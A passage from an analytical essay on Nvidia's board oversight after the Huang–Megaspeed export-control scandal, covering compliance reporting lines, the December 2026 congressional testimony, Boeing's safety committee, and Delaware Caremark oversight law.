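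Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman left the OpenAI board when he came back. Nvidia's board, by contrast, is planning no sweeping changes "at this time", a person familiar with the matter told Reuters in the report that AsiaOne carried. This is partly good for the oversight committee, because its members joined the board before the scandal and don't owe their seats to its outcome. But they have now declared "every confidence" in Huang, and if Kim reports that he misled them, they will have to admit that they misjudged him twice in one month.

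### A weaker threat

A board's strongest power over a chief executive is to dismiss him. Nvidia's directors dismissed Huang and reversed the decision eleven days later, which must affect how seriously he takes the threat of dismissal.

Suppose next summer the trade compliance team tells Nora Johnson that Huang has overruled it on a large order for a cloud company in Thailand. Her committee recommends that the board cancel the order, the board agrees, and Huang argues they are wrong and stalls. The directors could remove him, but they would remember that his last departure upset the whole stock market and led the president to intervene, and Huang would know they remembered. The directors would probably look for a compromise.

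I expect the board's reversal to matter more than Huang's removal, because it showed everyone involved how serious the consequences of acting are. Still, the removal may make him more careful about giving the directors a reason to do it again. Few boards ever push out a founder of his stature, and this one reportedly did so within two weeks of the first press report.

The committee therefore has to rely on other means, such as written recommendations and outside inspections. It can also maintain its own contacts with officials at BIS, who can stop a shipment by refusing a licence even if Huang disagrees.

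### Who runs the compliance teams day to day

Kress was chief executive when NVIDIA announced the committee, so its two compliance teams answered to her day to day. *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* (Estrada, 2026) treated this as a new responsibility for Kress, but six days later she was no longer chief executive.

Responsibility for the two teams most likely goes with the post of chief executive, which would mean that they now report to Huang. The senior security roles that Nvidia announced on 30 November all report to the chief executive. Nvidia does not appear to have said explicitly that the two teams do too, and it did not mention them when it reinstated Huang. Even if Kress had kept the teams as chief financial officer, she would be supervising them as Huang's subordinate. In either case, Huang, whose conduct is under investigation, is now at the top of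 the teams' ordinary chain of command.

Suppose a compliance manager finds an old file on how Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a customer. Kim would want to see it, and so might the Justice Department. Huang has promised to cooperate with Kim, and nothing public suggests that he would interfere. Still, an employee shouldn't have to wonder how the chief executive will feel about a document before handing it over. The oversight committee could easily fix this by instructing both teams to send anything about Megaspeed straight to Kim's lawyers, with a copy to the committee, and by forbidding executives to ask what they sent.

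### The chief compliance officer

Nvidia is also hiring its first chief compliance officer, the executive who makes sure a company has working systems for obeying the law, trains its staff and follows up on suspected violations. Press reports differ on whom the officer will answer to because Nvidia changed its plan.

The plan of 23 November called for the officer to report to the governance committee. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that the officer would "report to the CEO and Board of Directors" and oversee compliance across the company, including export controls. Stanciuc (2026) reported the new arrangement the same day in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*. Nvidia did not answer when Reuters asked why the three new roles report to Huang.

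Under the first plan, the compliance officer would have reported to the governance committee, whose members are all independent directors and do not include Huang. The officer now reports to Huang as chief executive and to the board, where Huang has a vote. To speak to the directors without him, the officer will need an executive session or a private conversation with one of the committees. Nvidia should give the officer a regular private session with the oversight committee.

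The table shows what Nvidia has announced for each post or team.

| Post or team | Plan on 17 or 23 November | Position since 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Team | Oversight committee, and Kress day to day | Presumably the oversight committee, and Huang day to day |
| Global Trade Compliance Team | Oversight committee, and Kress day to day | Presumably the same as the National Security Team |
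| Chief compliance officer | Governance committee | Huang and the board |
| Chief security officer | Not mentioned | Huang |
| Vice president of global intelligence and national security | Not mentioned | Huang |

Adrian Balfour, who chairs the advisory firm Envorso, told Reuters that it is "perfectly normal" for a compliance officer to report to both the chief executive and the board. He wanted to know which of them can hire and dismiss the officer and set the officer's pay. He also thought Trump's support made strong controls more necessary, because a company seen as politically protected has to show that its safeguards would work without that protection.

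John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, was harsher. He called the role "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive" and suspected that it might even give Huang more freedom by creating the appearance of monitoring where there was none. That is a strong conclusion about a job nobody has started yet, and Nvidia is at least considering outside candidates, who will have fewer friends at the company to protect. But Busenbark's worry is reasonable. A board that receives a reassuring report from a compliance officer every quarter may ask fewer questions of its own, and the report is more likely to be reassuring if Huang decides the officer's bonus.

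The new vice president may matter more for cases like Megaspeed. Martin reported that this executive will lead a team with government experience that will assess the national security risk of Nvidia's products, services and customers. Such a team might have asked in 2023 why a small offshoot of a Chinese gaming company suddenly wanted so many chips. But it will report its doubts about customers to Huang, and Nvidia's announcement doesn't mention any way for it to report to the directors.

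It is also unclear how this team will fit with the National Security Team that already reports to the oversight committee. If the new team takes over the older team's work, the committee could lose its direct view of customer risk within weeks of getting it. Nora Johnson could prevent that by asking for the new team's assessments of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia before Huang acts on them.

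### Investigations that continue

Huang's return ended none of the inquiries into him, Nvidia or Megaspeed.

| Investigator | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's investigating committee, with Joon Kim | Whether a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang | Continuing, with no public deadline |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors | Civil investigation open |
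| FBI | Huang's relationship with Alice Huang | Disclosed by Trump on 8 November; scope not public |
| US Justice Department, BIS and Singapore police | Megaspeed | Open, though BIS has paused its own inquiry |
| Three House committees | Huang, Nvidia and China | Began interviewing Huang on 1 December |

The SEC, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, is the newest of these investigators. According to Nolan, The Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC had opened an inquiry. The agency can seek fines but not prison sentences, and it can ask a court to bar a person from serving as a director or officer of a listed company. A bar would remove a chief executive even if the board and the president wanted to keep him. Nobody has reported that the SEC is seeking such a bar against Huang.

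The 34% rise in Nvidia's share price on the news of Huang's return could count against the company. Securities law is concerned with "material" facts, roughly those that a reasonable investor would consider important, and Nvidia's lawyers will struggle to argue that risks to Huang's job were unimportant to investors. The shareholders who sued on 10 November can also cite the rise. They and the SEC would still have to show that Nvidia said something misleading or had a duty to speak, because a company doesn't have to disclose every fact that would interest its investors.

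## The December hearings and the charge that Nvidia acted too late

In June 2026 Huang declined Warren's invitation to testify before the Senate Banking Committee and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*. Warren complained in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026) that he had still found time to dine with her colleagues.

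By December it would have been very hard for Huang to refuse. House members questioned him in private for nearly 12 hours on 1 December, and senators questioned him in public for about three hours on 3 December. On 2 December, the House members questioned Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, for nine hours, and his answers differed from Huang's on some important points.

### What Huang did not know or recall

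Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and John Moolenaar, chair of the Select Committee on the CCP, questioned Huang under oath, joined by the senior Democrat on each committee. The record is 253 pages long. EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026) reports that, by the committees' count, Huang answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. Lawyers usually tell witnesses not to guess under oath, so these counts prove little by themselves.

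According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), which the Republican majority wrote, Huang did not know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue they brought in, what checks Nvidia had made on the company or why it had stopped selling to it. These gaps are telling, even though the chief executive of a company as large as Nvidia can't remember every account. Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, a woman with whom Huang had an affair had run it, and he had had weeks to look up the figures.

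He also could not recall whether he held an active security clearance, what level he had held, or whether he had told the government about his affairs while he held one. The committee says the terms of a clearance require this disclosure.

On espionage, the interview produced the first specific way secrets could have leaked. At least once, in China, Alice Huang had unmonitored access to Jensen Huang's smartphone and PC, which held sensitive information about Nvidia's business. Jensen Huang has sworn that he never gave her anything confidential, in the statement carried by CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026) and again before the Senate. Even if he is telling the truth, she could have taken information from the devices herself, though nobody has shown that she copied a file.

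The access makes the board's early assurance about the company's secrets look hasty. The directors either had not heard about the devices or had heard and were not worried.

Huang said he had been unaware that Chinese intelligence was interested in Nvidia's technology and that the FBI had publicly warned about Chinese spying. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), the chairmen accused him of "willful blindness to his role in our national security". The phrase sounds legal because export law treats deliberate avoidance of the facts as a form of knowledge, but the chairmen were describing his general attitude and did not tie the accusation to a particular sale.

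### Where Teter's account differed

Huang testified repeatedly that Teter was responsible for export compliance and for checks on customers. Lawmakers told ABC News that Huang had said Teter was ultimately responsible (*Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls*, 2026). The next day Teter said "it really wasn't him", according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee. Teter described a group of about 52 people, and Meeks could not tell who reported to whom. *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Mast as saying that the two accounts conflicted. Nvidia said Teter's testimony "builds upon" Huang's.

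Meeks was paraphrasing a long interview from memory, but his description fits what Nvidia had told its shareholders about how it divided responsibility for compliance. It suggests that the oversight committee should first find out which of those 52 people can put an order on hold.

Teter also gave a different date for the end of sales to Megaspeed. In its statement of 17 November, the government said Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, and NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) gives the same month. Teter testified that he directed Nvidia to block sales in October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Both dates could be right if Nvidia stopped taking new orders in June and extended the block in October, perhaps to cover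 subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix, which Nvidia also blocked.

Whether the real break came in June or October matters for the suspicion of favouritism. A break in June would count in Jensen Huang's favour because Alice Huang was still in charge then, but by October she had already gone.

Teter recalled that a visit to Malaysia, during Nvidia's own check on equipment it had delivered, led him to say of Megaspeed, "Let's block them now." Raw Story's *5 explosive admissions from Nvidia lawyer in closed-door hearing transcript* (2026) quotes his reason: "we weren't able to get the access that we wanted to get". Nvidia later described the diversion claims against Megaspeed as thoroughly investigated and debunked in 2025. It is hard to see how the company could say that about a customer whose equipment it had tried and failed to inspect.

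He also indicated that Nvidia may not have told its server makers about the block. If it didn't, Megaspeed could have kept buying servers containing Nvidia's chips from those companies.

Another of Teter's answers suggests the standard Nvidia applied. He said that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips (the generation after the H200) as a sign of smuggling. For a customer with tens of thousands of chips, 50 could be a clerical error. But in the Tampa smuggling case, federal agents stopped 50 older chips at the border.

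### A request for help with an investigation

The testimony most damaging to Jensen Huang concerns a 2025 meeting in which he, Alice Huang, two senior Nvidia executives and a lawyer for Megaspeed discussed the Singapore government's investigation into her. Teter learned of the meeting by email and understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on".

He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, and soon afterwards to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Kessler sent him to the bureau's enforcement officials, who told him it would be "highly unusual" to discuss a continuing investigation. Asked whether Huang had wanted this done as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider the possibility". He added that he had "personal feelings" about Huang's reinstatement, partly because he believed Huang had withheld information from him.

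One innocent explanation is that Nvidia wanted to know why a large customer was under investigation, and asking BIS openly is a better way to find out than most. The enforcement officials seem to have disclosed nothing. But Teter apparently didn't know that his chief executive was having an affair with the woman who wanted the information. Mast told CNN he believed Teter had been "truthfully not aware" of it. A lawyer who knew would probably have refused to ask, or gone to the directors.

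That limits what the new reporting line can do. Nvidia's compliance staff can now go to the oversight committee without the chief executive's permission, but they can't report a conflict of interest they don't know about.

Alice Huang also asked for a job. The Republicans' summary says she approached a group of Nvidia employees in May 2026, while Jensen Huang was in Beijing, about a government affairs post in China. Meeks says Alice Huang asked Jensen Huang himself, that he told Teter, and that Teter, if Meeks remembered correctly, advised against it. She did not get the job. Meeks objected that Jensen Huang had not mentioned the request in his own interview.

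### The Senate hearing

On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. In 2025, when he was not under oath, he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Two days before the hearing he had declined to tell the House members whether he stood by that statement.

Huang's other assurances were narrower than they sound. In the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he wrote that, as far as he believed, Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them to China. But the legal definition of knowledge is wider than belief. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing* (Combs, 2026) reports his "firm belief" that Nvidia had broken no American law.

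Huang said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia would keep investigating. According to NPR, he also disclosed that he had learned in 2024 of the American investigation into Megaspeed. Nvidia continued to supply the company into 2025.

Several senators pressed Huang on who ultimately uses the chips. When Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about cloud companies that rent computing power to users linked to China's military, Huang answered that those users are "not my customers". Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked about companies affiliated with restricted customers. Huang replied that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, some of which it had learned about from recent news reports (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

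Nvidia had said only that it took input from senior levels of government before Huang returned as chief executive. Huang gave more detail, saying that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials give Nvidia's board assurances. If the officials came to reassure the directors, the directors probably knew what they would say before asking them.

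Huang mentioned the oversight committee in one sentence of his written statement, after the chief compliance officer and the vice president of global intelligence. He described neither its powers nor any work it had done. House members don't seem to have treated it as important either. The Foreign Affairs Committee's Republicans published five takeaways from each interview, and none of the ten mentions the oversight committee.

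Senators were more interested in the directors. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska wanted to subpoena them to ask what they had known about Huang's relationships and why they took him back. "I did not volunteer my affairs to the board," Huang told him, adding that the directors had not asked until recently. If the Banking Committee calls the directors, senators could ask Suzanne Nora Johnson under oath whether her committee can stop a sale.

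### Agreement about Huang, disagreement about Trump

Members of both parties were hostile. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, told Huang that he could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew" and said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Britt blamed Huang's mistakes on arrogance. Ricketts said he did not believe a word of the testimony. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, could not decide whether the explanation was wilful blindness or "just plain incompetence".

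The parties differed more over the government's share of the blame. Warren accused Huang of lying repeatedly and said that Trump's Commerce Department had cleared Nvidia's exports and reportedly silenced investigators looking into Megaspeed. In her opening statement, included in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), she also said that Huang had claimed to have counted every Megaspeed chip and that some of those chips were now reportedly turning up in Shanghai. Chris Coons, another Democrat, called for Trump to fire Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

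Most Republicans focused on Huang, but Thom Tillis of North Carolina also challenged the administration. He asked the Banking Committee to subpoena Lutnick, and the committee authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick fails to appear on 17 December. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, said Congress would keep questioning Nvidia and use subpoenas if necessary, EconoTimes reported.

The administration showed little sign of sharing the senators' suspicions. On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. A White House spokesman said the policy of keeping the best chips from "Chinese shell companies" was not new.

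Moolenaar and Mast want Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year. When they published Teter's interview on 7 December, they also called for further investigation. Their statement in *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) raises "real questions on whether NVIDIA maintained basic export control compliance systems". This goes further than the charge that Nvidia's measures came late, because it casts doubt on whether the earlier ones ever worked.

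### Who said it was too late

On 2 December, after Teter's interview, Meeks accused Nvidia of acting too late. He concluded that nobody had really been in charge of compliance, and that this was why Nvidia had advertised for a compliance officer only "at the last second", as Paoletto reported.

Two days later, Bloomberg Technology published an interview with an industry compliance specialist, who said Nvidia should have had a chief compliance officer and tracking software a decade ago. EconoTimes's summary of the interview does not name the specialist.

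Both were talking about the compliance officer, and the specialist was also talking about the software. Neither mentioned the oversight committee in the remarks that Newsweek and EconoTimes reported. Warren had come closer in her letter of 1 June, when she questioned whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight of exports. But the complaint that Nvidia acted too late also applies to the committee, and it can be tested against the dates.

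### The charge against the dates

A decade ago, in December 2016, Nvidia made most of its money from graphics cards for video games, and the US government had no general controls on AI chips. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, credits that administration, which took office in January 2017, with the "groundbreaking export controls" that Biden later expanded (Pottinger (2026)). The controls on Nvidia's data-centre chips came in October 2022, so tracking software in 2016 would have had almost nothing to enforce.

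The specialist's criticism about the compliance officer is stronger. Many large companies had one by 2016, and Nvidia already had some reason to worry about China. In 2015 the Commerce Department had put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List, including the centre in Tianjin whose Tianhe-1A machine ran partly on Nvidia processors. An officer hired then would have had years to build a compliance system before the 2022 controls took effect. Still, calling a company negligent for not preparing for rules that did not yet exist goes too far.

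The later warnings are harder to excuse.

| Warning | Date | Time until the oversight committee |
|---|---|---|
| BIS restricts sales of AI chips to China | October 2022 | 4 years 1 month |
| Reuters reports an underground trade in Nvidia's A100 chips in Shenzhen | June 2023 | 3 years 5 months |
| Huang learns of the American investigation into Megaspeed | 2024 | About 2 to 3 years |
| Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed | May 2025 | 18 months |
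| Prosecutors announce the Houston smuggling case | December 2025 | 11 months |
| Prosecutors charge a co-founder of Supermicro | March 2026 | 8 months |

The first of these needn't have led to a new committee, because companies often have to adapt to new rules and a board can't set up a committee for each one. But by mid-2023 there was public evidence that people were getting around the rules, and in 2024 the chief executive knew that the government suspected a particular large customer.

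Nvidia's delay after that had serious consequences. Megaspeed's accounts suggest that it did much of its buying in 2024, the year Huang heard about the investigation. The Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case placed its orders in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia didn't set up its committee until November 2026, so the committee can only investigate these purchases after the fact. A committee that began work in early 2024 could have asked about them while the orders were coming in.

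Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed for 6 to 21 months after Huang learned of the investigation, depending on when in 2024 he learned of it and whether June or October is the correct date for the block. That isn't necessarily illegal. An investigation doesn't establish wrongdoing, and a supplier that suddenly stops deliveries can alert a suspect whom the government is still watching. But a careful seller would at least have sent someone to count the servers. According to Teter, Nvidia tried to do so in 2025.

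How much of this is the directors' fault depends on what Huang and his executives told them, which isn't clear. If the governance committee heard about Megaspeed in 2024 and took no action, Neal, who chaired it, has a lot to explain. If nobody told the committee, the directors were relying on a chief executive with a private reason to keep quiet. The direct line from the compliance team to the board would then have been useful, and Nvidia could have created one without waiting for Congress.

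### The case for Nvidia

Nvidia says it complied with the law throughout, had a compliance team all along and is now adding to it. Huang told the Senate that a global team evaluates sales, checks customers and looks for red flags. He also conceded part of the charge, saying he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". His critics had been saying roughly the same thing, though he described it as a failure to understand rather than a choice.

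His stronger argument is that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The goods disappear after leaving the server makers that Nvidia supplies, and Nvidia cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia, tap a telephone or compel a bank to show who paid. Governments can do all three, and they can also make every seller follow the same rule. A company that refuses doubtful customers on its own may lose them to a less careful competitor. A private company that acts on rumour could also unfairly refuse honest buyers because their founders are Chinese.

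The government was also slow. BIS opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and blacklisted the company in November 2026, 13 to 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. BIS also waited until that month to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and Singapore. In February 2026 the official in charge of enforcement at BIS told a House hearing that the bureau needed more money, according to Govly's *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026). The specialist who accused Nvidia of acting too late agreed that enforcement in the region had long lacked resources. The Supermicro case also suggests that having a chief compliance officer does not guarantee compliance.

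This is a good defence against the charge that Nvidia should have caught people like Hsu, who bought through a supplier in North Carolina and lied about where the chips were going, but it is weak in the case of Megaspeed. Nvidia knew who the customer was, that the government was investigating it and, by Teter's account, that it would not allow a full inspection. Nvidia did not need police powers to tell the server makers to stop supplying Megaspeed.

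Nvidia has also helped keep the government's part of the job small. Warren said that Huang "lobbied hard" against chip export provisions in last year's defence bill and won another year without new restrictions. Members of Congress who believed Huang's public claim that there was no evidence of diversion had little reason to vote for more inspectors.

Teter's testimony about the H200 shows how closely the two sides worked together. Early in 2026, Kessler sent him draft security conditions for selling the chip to China. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies, collected their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call with several government departments. Some of the conditions existed to control what these buyers did with the chips, although regulators often consult an industry on new rules and it is sensible to ask buyers which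 terms they could meet. When questioners raised reports that two proposed intermediaries might be fronts for smuggling, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered.

Kessler arranged for those companies to be heard, so the government can't blame Nvidia alone. Senators can ask Lutnick about it on 17 December.

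## Boeing's safety committee and directors' duty of oversight

Nvidia's oversight committee is less than a month old and has no record to judge. Boeing's directors created their Aerospace Safety Committee more than seven years ago, in 2019, after two of the company's 737 MAX airliners crashed. Accident investigators, regulators and a Delaware judge have since published a great deal about how the company and its board behaved.

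### Boeing's board before the crashes

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor sent wrong readings to a flight-control program that Boeing had added to the MAX, and the program repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

At the time, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The Audit Committee dealt mainly with financial risk. The full board did not regularly set aside time for safety, and employees had no established way to take a safety concern to the directors. This account comes from the Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). The judge had to accept the shareholders' allegations as true at that stage of the case, but the shareholders had drawn them from Boeing's own minutes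 and emails.

The directors were also slow to react to the first crash. Their first call about it was optional and took place more than three weeks later. They put off any investigation of their own until regulators had finished theirs, and the second crash happened before then.

### The committee that Boeing created

In April 2019 Boeing's directors formed a temporary committee, which spent five months reviewing how the company designed and developed aircraft. In August, before announcing the results, the board approved a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee the safety of Boeing's products from design to delivery.

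The first chair was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral who had served on nuclear submarines and as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Boeing board establishes permanent Aerospace Safety Committee*. The other members were Lynn Good, who ran the electricity company Duke Energy, and Lawrence Kellner, a former chief executive of Continental Airlines. All three had worked in industries where mistakes can be fatal, but none had made a career of designing aircraft.

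The temporary committee also recommended a new safety organisation inside the company that would report to both senior management and the Aerospace Safety Committee, as Boeing (2019) announced. Nvidia's two compliance teams have much the same double reporting line.

Boeing, unlike Nvidia, has published its committee's charter. Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2021) requires at least three members, all independent, who should "to the extent possible" have experience in fields such as aviation, engineering or safety oversight. The current version (2025) keeps those terms and adds certification, the process of getting a regulator to approve an aircraft, to the list of subjects. This addition was sensible because Boeing had admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the MAX's flight-control program.

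### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as the plane climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The plug fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. The seats beside the hole happened to be empty, and nobody died.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to repair nearby rivets. Nobody recorded this, so nobody checked that the bolts were put back. In June 2025 the investigators attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. The charter in force at the time listed "manufacture" among the committee's subjects, so the directors can't argue that the problem was outside their remit.

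Other findings suggest that the missing bolts were more than bad luck. In February 2024, more than four years after the safety committee began, an expert panel ordered by Congress after the crashes reported a "disconnect" over safety between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company. Some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. The panel had done most of its work before the door plug failed. The New York Times reported that 737 MAX production failed 33 of 89 checks in an FAA audit after the accident. In May 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken a 2021 agreement by failing to build an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud.

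Boeing's position had improved by the end of 2025. In October, the FAA raised the limit it had set on 737 MAX production after the accident from 38 aircraft a month to 42. It had also begun to let Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for new aircraft again, which it had stopped Boeing from doing for the MAX in 2019. But the FAA was still seeking $3.1 million in fines for violations around the time of the accident. The Justice Department dropped its criminal case in November under a settlement that required Boeing to spend more on compliance and safety. The safety committee is now one of six standing committees on Boeing's board.

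### What the committee can take credit for

The committee gave Boeing's directors a regular place to discuss safety and a group of employees who had to report to them. The directors seem to have used the committee more after the door plug failed. It doubled its number of meetings in 2024, according to Fintool's *David Joyce*, a profile of the director who chairs it. The increase is to their credit, but it also suggests that they had been meeting too rarely.

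It is much harder to say whether the committee made Boeing's aircraft safer. No 737 MAX has crashed for the same reason since airlines began flying it again in late 2020, but by then Boeing had rewritten the software and regulators on several continents had examined it. Both would have done so whatever committees the board had. The improvement in 2025 came after the FAA put more inspectors in the factories and limited production, and after Boeing replaced its chief executive.

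Boeing's committee doesn't deserve all the blame for the door plug, because four directors who visit a factory twice a year won't find a missing work record. But they could have asked how often workers opened finished parts of an aircraft without recording it, and sent somebody to check the answer. Similarly, Nvidia's directors can ask how many customers have refused an inspection, even though they can't track every server sent to Malaysia themselves.

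Boeing can detect safety failures more easily than Nvidia can detect export violations. Boeing's inspectors can find missing bolts while an aircraft is still in the factory, and an accident becomes public within minutes. A reseller that sends Nvidia's chips to China has a strong reason to hide it, and Nvidia's directors may not find out for years. So a few years without reported problems would be even weaker evidence that Nvidia's committee works than that Boeing's does.

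### The two ways to breach the duty

In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors for failing to supervise a company. For a long time, the courts made such suits hard to win. In 1963, the state's Supreme Court held that directors could rely on the honesty of their subordinates until they had reason for suspicion.

A ruling of 1996 changed that. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million to settle charges over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement of the shareholders' claims against the directors, and wrote that a board must assure itself that the company has "information and reporting systems" good enough to tell it whether the company is obeying the law. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his reasoning in 2006. Under it, directors can breach the duty of oversight in two ways:

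- They make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting and monitoring legal risk.
- They have a system but consciously fail to use it, for example by ignoring a serious warning.

These claims usually fail because both require bad faith. Most Delaware companies protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a shareholder has to show disloyalty, which here means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Showing that the oversight system was weak isn't enough. *Board Compliance* (Armour, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) explains that judges leave the design of the system to the board.

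Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle. The claim belongs to the company, which suffered the loss, so its board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) must first show that at least half the directors couldn't make that decision fairly, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves. The shareholder must show this with specific facts before questioning any witnesses.

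In *Oversizing Caremark*, Shiman systematically studied oversight cases and concluded that the supposed revolution is "more rhetoric than reality". Delaware courts rarely impose liability, but fear of it has changed how boards behave.

### Ice cream and aircraft

Two later cases show what a shareholder needs to get past the first stage. Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 it recalled all its products after an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, killed three people. Its managers had received positive tests for years, but the board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss food safety, and none of the positive results appeared in its minutes.

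In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived the shareholders' lawsuit against Blue Bell's directors, who had argued that the company followed food regulations and that managers kept them informed about the business in general. Blue Bell sold only ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical" and the directors had to make their own effort to monitor it. The case later settled for $60 million.

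Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied this reasoning to Boeing in September 2021. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), she found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach: that the directors had no system for overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash, and that they ignored the warning the crash gave them. She inferred bad faith partly from the lead director's public statements, which described a much quicker response to the crash than the board had made. Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes that she dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers.

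The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The settlement also required Boeing to appoint an ombudsman for employees' concerns and to add a director with safety experience. No court decided whether the directors acted in bad faith. Blue Bell and Boeing are therefore good evidence of what a complaint needs to survive a motion to dismiss, but they don't show what would happen at a trial.

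### Suits against Nvidia's directors

Nvidia's shareholders began suing within days of Huang's 8 November admission. An early proposed class action against Nvidia and Huang concerns what they told investors (Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Over CEO's Fling With Suspected Spy*). At least two later cases are derivative suits that also name the directors.

Steve Schnipper sued in federal court in California on 18 November, the day after Nvidia announced the oversight committee. The defendants include Huang, Colette Kress and a group of current and former directors. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026) reports that he accuses them of breaching their duties and approving misleading statements between October 2025 and November 2026. He relies on an Nvidia spokesman's statement to the New York Times in October 2025 that the company's compliance team had found Megaspeed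 to have "no China shareholders", and that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's data centres several times and found no diversion. Schnipper contrasts this with a Commerce Department official's visit to a Megaspeed data centre in 2024, which left the official suspicious. He wants damages and changes to Nvidia's governance.

A lawsuit in California federal court also accuses directors and executives of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring warnings about Huang's affair, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair*. Directors often sell some shares when the price has risen as much as Nvidia's, so the total is weak evidence of insider trading. The plaintiffs would need to show what each seller knew when selling.

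The Jennis Trust filed the most recent suit on 4 December, in the Delaware Court of Chancery. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia investor sues board for damage caused by rehiring Huang* (2026), the trust claims that the board breached its duties by rehiring Huang and that Huang breached his by concealing the relationship. The claim about rehiring isn't really an oversight claim, because it challenges a decision the directors made. Courts give directors a lot of freedom in such decisions if the directors informed themselves and had no personal interest. The trust's best argument is probably that the directors rehired Huang before Joon Kim had finished his inquiry.

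The trust suggests that the losses could include Nvidia's $290 billion share buyback plan, on the theory that Huang's secret kept the share price too high. Even if that is right, the loss is only the amount Nvidia overpaid. For example, if Nvidia spent $10 billion at prices 10% too high, it overpaid by about $900 million.

A fall in the share price is a loss to shareholders rather than to Nvidia, so plaintiffs in a derivative suit have to show some other damage to the company, such as a fine. Nvidia made a lot of money from Megaspeed, so the plaintiffs may have to address how a court should calculate damages when a company profited from skirting the rules, a question Shapira (2025) raises in *Conceptualizing Caremark*.

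### Applying the test to Nvidia

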